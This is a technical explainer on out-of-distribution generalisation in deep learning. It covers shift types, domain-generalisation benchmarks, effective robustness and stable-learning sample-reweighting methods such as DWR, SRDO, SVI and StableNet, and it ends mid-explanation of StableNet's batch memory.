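# Out-of-distribution generalisation in deep learning: Deep Stable Learning and other methods

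## Why networks fail on data unlike their training set

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate on test data drawn from a different distribution than its training data. Deep networks, the many-layered models used in most current image and language systems, often lose accuracy on such data. For example, a network for reading X-rays may do well on new patients at the hospital that supplied its training images but poorly at another hospital. A domain is a subset of data collected under one condition, such as photographs, sketches or images from one hospital. Models are trained on source domains and tested on a target domain that was not used in training.

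*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dog classifier whose training images mostly show dogs in water. Water is then correlated with the label "dog", so an ordinary network learns to use both the dog and the water to predict the label. The paper's saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, highlight the dog and the water around it. Such a network is prone to miss a dog on dry land and to label a cat in water as a dog.

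Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, half of dogs and half of cats, and the backgrounds of dogs and cats are swapped in the test set. One rule labels an image "dog" whenever the background contains water. Another uses only the animal's shape, which is sometimes blurred or half hidden, so it is right only 85% of the time, whatever the background.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in water | 450 | 50 |
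| Dogs on grass | 50 | 450 |
| Cats in water | 50 | 450 |
| Cats on grass | 450 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the background rule | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 85% | 85% |

Training favours the background rule because it makes fewer mistakes than the shape rule. Combining the two cues does not improve accuracy if the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background. When the cues disagree, the background is right in about 135 of the 1,000 training images and the shape in about 85, so the best combined rule always follows the background. The classifier would again score 90% on new images from the same source, so testing on them would not reveal the problem. When the association between background and class reverses, the classifier does far worse than chance.

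Real losses are usually milder, but they can still be large. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. The network misclassified 19.06% of animal images taken at the same ten locations on other days, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative increase at new locations was larger. The visible background therefore cannot explain the whole gap; lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations. Beery and colleagues doubt that the mix of species explains the gap, because it was similar overall in the two sets of locations.

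### What ordinary training takes for granted

The standard way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool all the training data and minimise the average loss. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a classifier f, and a loss ℓ that measures the error on one example, ERM looks for the f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The goal of training is a low expected loss on future data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains how minimising the training loss is meant to achieve this. The training examples are independent draws from some distribution P(X, Y) over inputs and labels, so their average loss estimates the expected loss under P. If future examples also come from P, a low training loss is good evidence of a low future loss, given enough data. If they come from another distribution Q, this reasoning no longer applies,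 because the training loss only estimates the loss under P. In the dog example, the background rule has an expected error of 10% under P and 90% under Q. ERM found the better rule for P, which is all it is designed to do.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given input. Either factor, or both, can change between training and test data.

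In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a wild animal classifier may be trained on daytime pictures and then used on night-time ones, which look different even though the correct label for a bobcat hasn't changed.

In label shift, the label proportions P(Y) change while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose that coyotes appear in 30% of the training pictures but only 3% of the pictures from a new site, and look the same in both. A classifier that has learned the old proportions will label unclear pictures "coyote" too often at the new site.

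In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes between the training and test domains. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example in which a circle is labelled A in the training domains and B in the test domain. A model can hardly learn the new label without some knowledge of the test domain.

Real data rarely change in only one of these ways. The camera-trap locations, for example, differ in both scenery and mix of species.

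In the dog example, anyone who sees the whole photograph can name the animal in both training and testing, so P(Y|X) is unchanged for the whole image and the change is covariate shift. But for a classifier that uses only the background, the relation between input and label has reversed. Much of the research on OOD generalisation studies cases like this, where the task stays the same but the shortcut stops working.

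The link between water and "dog" is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Zhang, Cui and their co-authors trace such links to correlations among the features themselves. Water predicts the label only because it appears alongside fur and ears in the training images. In their hardest test setting, they deliberately reverse the link. For example, the training set might show dogs mostly on grass and cats mostly on sofas, while the test set swaps the two.

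Domain generalisation, domain adaptation and OOD detection are easy to confuse. In domain generalisation, a model trains on one or more source domains and must be accurate on a target domain from which no data are available during training. In domain adaptation, target data are available during training, usually without labels. In OOD detection, a system only has to flag unfamiliar inputs so that a person or another system can handle them.

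### The datasets and the usual test

Nearly all of this work uses the same few image collections. The counts below for the first five come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Their version of Terra Incognita is much smaller than Beery and colleagues' original, which had 57,868 images from 20 locations, in 15 classes.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
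| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product pictures, real-world photos | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | four camera-trap locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |
| NICO++ | ten shared contexts, plus ten for each class | 80 | about 232,400 |

VLCS is the oldest idea of the group. It combines the photo collections PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, and its five classes, as *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists them, are bird, car, chair, dog and person. The domains differ only through the habits of the people who collected the pictures. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, thought that too easy. Features from deep networks already bridged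 much of the difference, and anyone short of photographs could simply collect more. They built PACS to include styles that are scarce by nature, such as sketches, and showed that its domains lie further apart than those of VLCS. (Within PACS itself sketches are not scarce: *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 3,929 of them against 1,670 photos.)

Office-Home covers everyday objects, and its product domain shows them without a background, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). DomainNet is far larger. To build it, Peng, Huang and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting", and twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results (*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, 2018). Its quick drawings came from players of an online game. Terra Incognita, the camera-trap data, has perhaps the most natural shift of these datasets. *WildIng*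 (2026) pairs it with pictures from the Serengeti to study shift between continents.

NICO labels each image with its object and its context, such as "on grass" or "in water", so it is the closest match to the dog example. In the original version, the contexts differ from class to class, which rules out some standard experiments. NICO++ adds ten contexts that all classes share.

Researchers usually test on these datasets by leaving one domain out. For PACS, they train on photos, art and cartoons and test on sketches, then repeat this with each of the other domains hidden and report the average of the four accuracies. The average can hide large differences between domains. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that ERM with a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.8% on hidden photos but 77.9% on hidden cartoons. On DomainNet it reached 60.6% on photos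 and 12.8% on quick drawings. The high scores on photos are weaker evidence of generalisation to unseen domains, because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it saw either dataset.

Each trained model is tested on only one new domain, whereas a model in use may meet many. Zhang and colleagues, in the NICO++ paper, call this a compromise forced by the small number of domains. If researchers use the hidden domain to choose settings, the test also no longer measures performance on unseen data, and some papers do not report how settings were chosen.

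### Effective robustness

A model may score higher on the target domain only because it is more accurate overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for the first.

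To separate the two things, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with standard accuracy on one axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the other. With a suitable scaling of the axes the points fall close to a straight line. Call β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

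where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicted 70% for the first model above and 80% for the second (invented values), their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points.

A model on the line has an effective robustness of ρ = 0, however accurate it is. Adding training data from the same distribution moves a model along the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution doesn't affect effective robustness.

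A method can raise effective robustness, ρ, by lowering standard accuracy more than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors. On a test of small changes between video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they averaged 8.5 points less accuracy on the shifted frames than comparable networks without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also require positive relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the method. Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line, so values from different baselines are not directly comparable.

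### Why no method can cover every shift

Suppose, in the earlier dog example, that every training dog is in water and every training cat is on grass. Naming the animal and naming the background are then two different tasks that both fit the training data perfectly. A dog on grass should be labelled "dog" under the first task and "cat" under the second, so any classifier trained on this data will get it wrong under one of them. Better optimisation cannot determine which task is intended, because the training data are identical in both cases, so the choice has to depend on something outside the data.

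Adding source domains reduces the number of rules that fit the training data, but still leaves more than one. A few pictures of dogs on grass would eliminate the rule based on background, but the remaining rules could agree on every source domain and still make different predictions on the target domain.

Zhang and colleagues put a number on one part of this in the NICO++ paper. Let f_tr and f_te be the true labelling rules in the training and test domains. Concept shift is the rate at which the two rules disagree, measured on whichever domain gives the larger value. Covariate shift is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often any two classifiers of the permitted type disagree. Then for every classifier h,

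test error of h ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training error of h.

The proof takes two steps. First, on the test domain, the labelling rules f_tr and f_te disagree at most as often as f_tr disagrees with the classifier h plus the test error, which is how often h disagrees with f_te. Second, the rate at which h disagrees with f_tr on the test domain can exceed its training error by at most the covariate shift. The same argument works with the domains exchanged. If the inputs do not change but the rule changes on 30% of them, a classifier that fits the training data perfectly must be wrong on 30% of the test data, however it was trained.

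The theorem is sound, but the estimates for real datasets are harder to accept. For PACS, concept shift is estimated at 0.537 and covariate shift at 0.325. If these were error rates, any classifier that fits the training data would have an error of at least 21% on the test data. But PACS uses the same labels for the same kinds of object in every domain. The estimates use networks trained on the training and test data in place of the true labelling rules, so "concept shift" rises whenever an ordinary network transfers badly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the more natural view that the true relation between image and label probably stays the same across domains in PACS and similar datasets. That view leaves room for a better method without identifying one.

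Their own conclusion is that every method, ERM included, rests on an assumption about what stays fixed, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance. ERM takes the whole distribution to be fixed, and despite that it turns out to be hard to beat. The main alternatives bet on less:

- Stable learning and its deep version, StableNet, need the relation between the relevant features and the label to hold everywhere, and enough variety in the training data for sample weights to separate those features from the rest.
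- Invariant risk minimisation needs a representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is best in every domain.
- Group DRO needs the target data to be a new mixture of groups already known in training.
- Last-layer retraining needs the network to have learned the relevant features already, with only its final layer leaning on the wrong ones.
- CORAL and DANN need features that look alike across the source domains to look alike in the target too, and still to tell the classes apart.
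- Data augmentation needs someone to guess which changes will occur and to imitate them without altering the label.
- Weight averaging needs solutions in broad, flat regions of the training loss to survive a shift better than solutions in narrow ones.
- Large-scale pretraining needs the pretraining data to contain something like the target, and fine-tuning that does not wipe out what the network learned from it.
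- Reinforcement learning for language models, as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning, needs practice on a model's own answers to preserve more of its general skill than imitation of given answers does.

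## Stable learning in linear models: weighting samples to make features independent

Stable learning weights the training examples so that the input features become statistically independent, then trains an ordinary model on the weighted data. A feature that predicts the label only because it tends to occur with other features should then lose its predictive power. Researchers first developed the method for linear models with a handful of features, where they could calculate the effect of the weights exactly. StableNet later extended it to deep networks.

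The method divides the features into two groups. The stable features, S, determine the label, apart from random noise, and do so in the same way in every environment. The unstable features, V, have no effect on the label, but they may correlate with S, and that correlation may change from one environment to the next. In the dog example, fur and ears belong to S and water belongs to V. Formally, the expected label depends on S alone:

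E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S] = f(S).

Nobody knows in advance which features belong to which group. There is also only one training set, and it has no domain labels, so nobody can compare domains and keep the features that behave the same way in all of them.

### Balancing weights in causal inference

The weighting method comes from research on cause and effect. If doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. One remedy is to count the younger treated patients and the older untreated patients more heavily, so that both groups have the same age distribution. Any remaining difference in recovery is due to the drug, provided the groups do not differ in some other way that affects recovery. Statisticians calculate these weights from each patient's probability of receiving the treatment,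 or search directly for weights that make the groups' average characteristics match.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, applied this to prediction. A drug study has one treatment, which is known from the start, whereas a classifier has many features and nobody knows which ones matter. They therefore treat each feature in turn as if it were the treatment, and look for a single set of weights that balances all the other features every time. For binary features they minimise

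Σⱼ ‖ (mean of X₋ⱼ where Xⱼ = 1) − (mean of X₋ⱼ where Xⱼ = 0) ‖²,

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except the j-th and the means are weighted. With unlimited data, a weight of 1/P(x), the inverse of how often an example's combination of features occurs, brings this sum to zero. Every combination then carries the same total weight, so the features are independent of one another, and Kuang and colleagues prove that V is then independent of the label too.

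This requires every combination of features to occur in the training data, a condition statisticians call overlap. Twenty binary features have more than a million combinations. Kuang and colleagues call overlap a strong assumption, and calculate that the expected imbalance in a finite sample grows with more features and shrinks with more examples. Their full method first compresses the features with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can reconstruct its input, because a shorter code is easier to balance.

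### Why a regression uses V at all

Weighting the samples is unnecessary if the model can represent f(S) exactly. Given enough data, least squares will then find f(S) and give V a coefficient of zero, even if V correlates strongly with S. Once the model has accounted for S, V cannot reduce the error any further.

The problem arises when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients reproduces f(S). Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, write the true relation as

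Y = Sβ + g(S) + ε,

where ε is noise and g(S) is the part that a linear model omits, such as a product of two features. If there is a single unstable feature V with mean zero, and it does not correlate with S, its least-squares coefficient is

E[V·g(S)] / E[V²].

This is zero only if V is uncorrelated with the omitted term, g(S). Otherwise V gets a nonzero coefficient because it partly predicts g(S). If V also correlates with S, errors in the coefficients of S distort the coefficient of V, and vice versa.

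### A worked example

Let S₁ and S₂ be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let

Y = S₁ + S₂ + S₁·S₂.

A third feature, V, equals S₁·S₂ in 90% of cases and −S₁·S₂ in the other 10%. A linear model of S₁, S₂ and V is misspecified because it has no product term. V has mean zero, its square is always 1, and it is uncorrelated with S₁ and S₂. Its coefficient is therefore the average of V·S₁·S₂, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the fitted model is S₁ + S₂ + 0.8V. Adding S₁·S₂ as a fourth feature would reduce V's coefficient to zero, but this requires knowing which term is missing.

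Weighting the samples can achieve the same without that knowledge. If the three features were independent, each of their eight combinations would have a probability of 1/8. In the training data, the four combinations with V = S₁·S₂ have a probability of 9/40 each, and the other four have a probability of 1/40 each. The weight for each combination is 1/8 divided by its probability in the training data.

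| | Share of the data | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = S₁·S₂ | 90% | 5/9 | 50% |
| V = −S₁·S₂ | 10% | 5 | 50% |

In the weighted data V agrees with S₁·S₂ exactly half the time, so its coefficient is 0 and the fitted model is S₁ + S₂. Whether this is an improvement depends on the test data:

| How often V = S₁·S₂ in the test data | Mean squared error without weights | Mean squared error with weights |
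|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 1.00 |

The weighted model has the same error in every row because it no longer uses V. But on data like the training set, its error is much higher than the unweighted model's, and the unweighted model has the lower error whenever V agrees with S₁·S₂ in more than 70% of cases. Stable learning therefore helps only if the correlation weakens a good deal or reverses.

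Weighting also wastes data. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. In the worked example it is 36% of the data, so 1,000 examples are worth only 360. The 100 examples in which V disagrees with S₁·S₂ carry half of the total weight, and any noise in them has a large influence on the result. If V agreed with S₁·S₂ in 99% of cases, the effective sample size would fall to about 4%. If it always agreed, no weights could separate the two, just as no weights could help when every training dog is in water.

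### Two ways to find the weights

The worked example uses known probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate the weights from data. The 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues introduced Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), which looks for weights that make the covariance of every pair of features small:

minimise Σ Cov_w(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j.

DWR fits the regression at the same time and limits how much the weights may vary.

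Zero covariance between pairs of features is a weaker condition than independence. In the worked example, every pair already has zero covariance, because the dependence only appears among all three features together. DWR would therefore leave the weights equal, and V would keep its coefficient of 0.8. Kuang and colleagues note that one can add higher-order terms to the penalty. In their simulations, the penalty without these terms was enough, because V also correlated with individual stable features, and removing that correlation weakened V's link to the omitted term.

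In one of these simulations, the training set had 2,000 examples with ten features, one of which was spuriously correlated with the outcome. Across the test environments, that correlation ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The error in the coefficients of V fell from 0.332 with least squares to 0.077 with DWR. The average prediction error fell only from 0.514 to 0.473, but its standard deviation across environments fell from 0.090 to 0.012. As in the worked example, least squares was better where the correlation resembled the one in training.

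In a second set of simulations, also with 2,000 examples, DWR helped less when there were more features. It cut the error in the coefficients of V from 0.243 to 0.052 with ten features, but only from 0.661 to 0.606 with forty.

Kuang and colleagues also predicted air pollution from weather data, training on one US state and testing on ten. DWR was worse than the standard methods in states whose weather resembled that of the training state, but became better as the difference grew. However, they had used data from four of the ten states for validation, so those four were not unknown.

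Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, aimed for full independence with a method called the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO). SRDO makes a second copy of the data by drawing each feature's values separately at random. Each feature has about the same distribution in the copy as in the original, but the features are no longer linked. A classifier then learns to distinguish rows of the copy from real rows. If it estimates odds of 3 to 1 that a row comes from the copy, that combination of features is about three times as common in the copy as in the real data, so the row gets a weight of 3. In the worked example, a perfect classifier would give exactly the weights 5/9 and 5. A linear classifier would find no difference between the two sets, because it cannot represent a link among three features.

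Shen and colleagues also explain why correlated features make misspecification worse. Suppose that the omitted term is never larger than δ. The error in the coefficients can then be as large as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, that is, their variance in the direction in which they vary least. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, γ is 0.1, so the coefficients can be off by ten times δ even with infinite data. Making the features independent raises γ to 1. But uneven weights amplify the noise in the labels, which adds an error proportional to

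√(E[w²] / n).

Since the weights average 1, this is one over the square root of the effective sample size. Weighting therefore reduces one error but increases another, and with little data the increase can cancel the reduction.

Their simulations show this trade-off. With correlations of 0.9 between paired features and 10,000 examples, SRDO reduced the average prediction error from 1.574 to 1.269. With 500 examples, its error was 1.385, against 1.382 for least squares. The simulations favour SRDO because the omitted term lies along the direction in which the features vary least, the worst case for least squares. In a test on real house prices, Shen and colleagues trained the models on houses built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO performed about as well as the other methods on houses from the first two of six building periods, and better on the later four.

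Cui and Athey, who had worked on both of Kuang's papers, made the general case for stable learning in a 2022 article. Machine-learning researchers usually use causal inference for decisions about interventions, but Cui and Athey argued that it can also improve ordinary prediction where stability, explainability or fairness matters.

### What the weights can achieve in theory

Until 2022 the evidence that independence leads a model to the right features was mostly experimental. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, supplied proofs. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features S for which

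E[Y | S] = E[Y | X],

where X is the full set of features. In other words, it is the smallest set that predicts the expected label as well as all the features together. In the worked example it consists of S₁ and S₂. A feature that affects only how widely the label scatters around its expected value does not belong to it. Xu and colleagues prove that there is only one such set, and that it is also the smallest set that allows the best possible predictions on the test data.

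Two theorems then connect this set to the weights. They concern a linear regression on weighted data in which all the features are independent:

- If a feature is outside the minimal stable variable set, its coefficient is zero under any weights that make the features independent.
- If a feature is in the set, there are some weights that make the features independent and give it a coefficient other than zero.

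The first theorem holds because the weights depend only on the features, so they do not change the expected label for a given input, which is still f(S). After weighting, V is independent of S and therefore uncorrelated with f(S) and with the label. V is also uncorrelated with every other feature, so a linear regression gives it a coefficient of zero. This is true even if f is nonlinear.

The second theorem is weaker because it covers only some weights. Suppose Y = S₁·S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Neither feature correlates with Y, so a linear regression gives both a coefficient of zero, even though together they determine Y. Xu and colleagues acknowledge such failures but consider them very rare.

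The theorems depend on demanding conditions:

- The shift is a pure covariate shift.
- The training and test distributions have the same support, meaning that the same inputs are possible in both.
- Every combination of possible feature values has a positive probability density in training.
- The weights make the features exactly independent.
- The amount of data is infinite.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible model would learn f(S) without any weights, since it would not be misspecified. The theorems therefore support weighting mainly for models that are too simple for the task, or as a way to select features before training a more flexible model. Later tests of StableNet address the separate question of what weights do in large networks. The theory also covers only regression and binary classification, because an expected label has no clear meaning for labels such as dog,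 horse and guitar.

Xu and colleagues tested feature selection on simulated data with 10,000 examples and ten features, five of them stable. They ranked the features with each method, kept the top five, and trained a small neural network on those. DWR and SRDO found the stable features more reliably than eight other selection methods, and the networks trained on their selections had the lowest errors in new environments. DWR failed when the spurious correlation was strong and the outcome depended on the features in a complex, non-linear way, as expected, since it removes only pairwise correlations. All the methods benefited from keeping exactly five features, because the correct number is unknown with real data.

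### Finite data and Sparse Variable Independence

With finite data, the coefficients contain two further errors, one from the limited number of examples and the other from the difference between the estimated and ideal weights. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on these errors. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) argues that they are a serious problem in practice. Weights learned from a finite sample almost never make the features fully independent, so V usually keeps part of its coefficient.

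They also object that DWR and SRDO remove correlations among the stable features, which is unnecessary and can reduce the effective sample size. If two stable features that each take the value +1 or −1 agree in 95% of cases, making them independent reduces the effective sample size to 19% of the data, although neither feature is spurious. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, DWR reduced it to as little as a tenth of the data when the sample was small.

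Their method, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), alternates between weighting the examples and selecting features:

1. DWR finds weights that reduce the covariance between pairs of features.
2. A model trains on the weighted data with a penalty on the number of features it uses. This gives each feature i a probability μᵢ of being stable.
3. In the next round, the covariance between features i and j counts only by a factor of 1 − μᵢμⱼ, so the weights no longer have to separate two features that both appear to be stable.
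4. After several rounds, a new model trains on the selected features alone.

To justify the penalty, Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about the lasso, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. If the correlations between S and V are weak enough, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the stable features approaches 1 as the sample grows. Weights that reduce these correlations without removing them may therefore be good enough.

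However, the proof also assumes that the omitted term is uncorrelated with V, which is false in the worked example. There, V is uncorrelated with S₁ and S₂, but the lasso would still keep V because its coefficient of 0.8 is too large for the penalty to shrink to zero. So the penalty can remove small leftover coefficients, but the weights must first remove the correlation between V and the omitted term.

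The main experiment fits a linear model to an outcome that also contains a product of three stable features. The table gives the average prediction error across the test environments and the error in the worst one.

| Method | Average error, 1,000 examples | Worst error, 1,000 examples | Average error, 2,000 examples | Worst error, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.554 |
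| DWR | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.698 | 0.433 | 0.499 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.380 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR and SRDO did worse than least squares even in the worst environment, where they should help most. With 2,000 examples, their worst errors were lower than that of least squares, but their average errors were about the same. SVI did best throughout. With 1,000 examples, selecting features with the penalty but without weights gave an average error of 0.498, while a single round of SVI gave 0.374. Most of the gain therefore came from combining weights with selection, and repeating the process added a little more. However, the data suit SVI because the stable features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, which makes separating them especially harmful.

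For non-linear data, Yu and colleagues replace DWR with SRDO and run the procedure only once. In one setting with 25,000 examples, an ordinary small network had an average error of 0.249, and SRDO alone had 0.231. Selecting features without weighting gave 0.176, and combining the two gave 0.126, so selection reduced the error more than weighting did. With 15,000 examples, which is still a lot of data for so small a problem, SRDO alone did worse than the ordinary network, at 0.244 against 0.221.

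SVI also did well on two real datasets. The first was the house price data, where the models were again trained on houses from 1900 to 1919. SVI had lower errors than the other methods in four of five later periods, and its lead grew with the age gap between training and test houses. For the second dataset, Yu and colleagues trained models on data about white women to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods performed about equally well on the four other groups of women. Every method lost accuracy on the five groups of men, but SVI lost the least.

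## How Deep Stable Learning works

StableNet applies sample weighting to a deep network. In a linear model, the features are columns of a table that exists before training begins. An image network computes its own features from the pixels, and they change with every training step. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced StableNet, name two obstacles to learning weights for such features:

- Image features depend on one another in non-linear ways, so removing their correlations, as DWR does, can leave much of the dependence in place.
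- The linear methods learn a weight for every training example, using the whole dataset at once. A deep network trains on small batches, so each step covers only a fraction of the data, and storing and processing all the features at every step would cost too much.

StableNet measures non-linear dependence with random cosine functions, and it keeps a small memory of earlier batches as a substitute for the whole dataset.

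The method treats the network as two parts. The first, f, turns an image x into a list of numbers, the features z = f(x), and the second, g, turns the features into a prediction. In ResNet-18, the network that Zhang and colleagues mostly use, f produces 512 features per image. Like the linear methods, StableNet treats all features alike and is designed to make every pair independent.

These 512 features are not labelled with what they represent. The linear theory assumes that each feature is either stable or unstable, but a single feature in a network may rise with both fur and water. Sample weights cannot separate the two in that case, because they only weaken the dependence between different features.

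### Why zero correlation is not enough

Let A equal −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B = A². B depends completely on A, yet their covariance is

E[AB] − E[A]·E[B] = E[A³] − 0 = 0.

B is high at both ends of A's range and low in the middle, so a straight line can't describe the relation. A method that removes only correlations would make no correction here.

The dependence becomes visible after a suitable transformation of A and B. StableNet uses random Fourier functions, which have the form

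h(x) = √2·cos(ωx + φ),

where the frequency ω comes from a standard normal distribution and the phase φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. With ω = 1 and φ = 0 for both variables, the example gives:

| A | B | √2·cos(A) | √2·cos(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The two transformed variables are identical, so their correlation is 1 and their covariance is 0.094. The cosine has the same value at −1 and 1, which turns the U-shaped relation into a straight line.

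A single function can also fail to detect the dependence. For example, when φ = π/2, the function of A is −√2·sin(A), which has opposite values at −1 and 1, and its covariance with any function of B is zero. StableNet therefore draws several functions for each feature.

If the covariance is zero for every choice of frequencies and phases, the two variables must be independent, because the averages of such cosines completely determine the joint distribution of A and B. When all the covariances are zero, these averages are the same as they would be if A and B were independent, so the joint distribution is too.

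Zhang and colleagues reach the same condition through kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. With a suitable kernel, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a standard kernel measure of dependence, is zero only when the variables are independent. But HSIC compares every example with every other, so doubling the number of examples quadruples the computation. Zhang and colleagues also consider mutual information, another general measure of dependence, but it needs approximations that are hard to combine with common image networks.

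Random Fourier functions are a substitute that needs less computation, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of examples. *Random Fourier Features* (Gundersen, 2019) traces them to a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Recht, who used them to approximate kernels with a short list of random features. For the functions in StableNet, the average of h(x)·h(y) over all frequencies and phases is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2).

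### From covariances to a single score

For features A and B, StableNet draws functions u₁, …, u₅ and v₁, …, v₅ and calculates the covariance of each uₚ(A) with each v_q(B). This gives a table of 25 numbers, Σ̂_AB. The dependence score is the table's squared Frobenius norm, which is simply the sum of the squares of its entries:

I_AB = ‖Σ̂_AB‖²_F = Σₚ Σ_q Cov(uₚ(A), v_q(B))².

The score is never negative, and a value near zero suggests that A and B are close to independent. Using more functions makes the test more accurate but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues consider five per feature sufficient, citing earlier research on independence tests.

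However, that research tested fixed data, whereas StableNet adjusts the weights until the score is low. With only a few functions, the weights may remove the covariances that the score includes but leave other dependence in place. Drawing new functions at every step makes this less likely.

The score also depends on the scale of the features. If a feature varies only between 0 and 0.01, a cosine with a typical frequency is almost a straight line over that range, so the score detects little beyond linear correlation. Rescaling the features first would avoid this.

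Like DWR, StableNet compares only two features at a time, so it would miss the three-way link in the worked example for linear models, however many cosines it uses.

### Learning the weights and training the network

Each of the n training examples gets a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights add up to n. StableNet looks for the weights that minimise the total dependence score over all pairs of features,

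Σ_{i<j} ‖Σ̂_{ZᵢZⱼ;w}‖²_F,

where Zᵢ is the i-th feature and Σ̂_{ZᵢZⱼ;w} is the table of weighted covariances for features i and j. The network then trains on the weighted loss,

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(g(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Training alternates between the two, because each change to the network changes the features, and the new features need new weights.

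In the dog example, images of dogs on dry land and cats in water weaken the correlation between the dog's features and water, so the method gives these images larger weights. A mistake on one of them then adds more to the training loss, which makes water less useful as a cue for "dog".

The dependence score affects only the weights, so the network is not penalised for producing correlated features. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with disentanglement methods, which reduce dependence between the features themselves and so change what they represent. StableNet changes how much each image counts, which affects the network only through the weighted loss. The weights matter most while the network is still making mistakes, because once it fits every training image almost perfectly, all the losses are close to zero and weighting them makes little difference.

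Even the best weights cannot make all the features independent, because a batch of 100 images has only 100 weights to adjust and the total score has about 3.3 million terms (512 features form 130,816 pairs, with 25 covariances per pair). To save computation, StableNet can calculate the score on a random selection of features. Using 30% of the features leaves about 9% of the pairs.

### A memory of earlier batches

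Learning weights from one batch at a time is unreliable. In a batch of 100 images, two independent features will typically have a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative, by chance. Weights fitted to that batch would correct for this chance correlation, but the next batch would have different ones.

Learning the weights on the full dataset would avoid this but be very slow, because keeping them up to date would require running every training image through the network again after each step.

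StableNet instead keeps k groups of saved features and weights, each the size of one batch. For every new batch of B images, it stacks the saved groups and the new features:

Z_O = (Z_G1, …, Z_Gk, Z_L), w_O = (w_G1, …, w_Gk, w_L).

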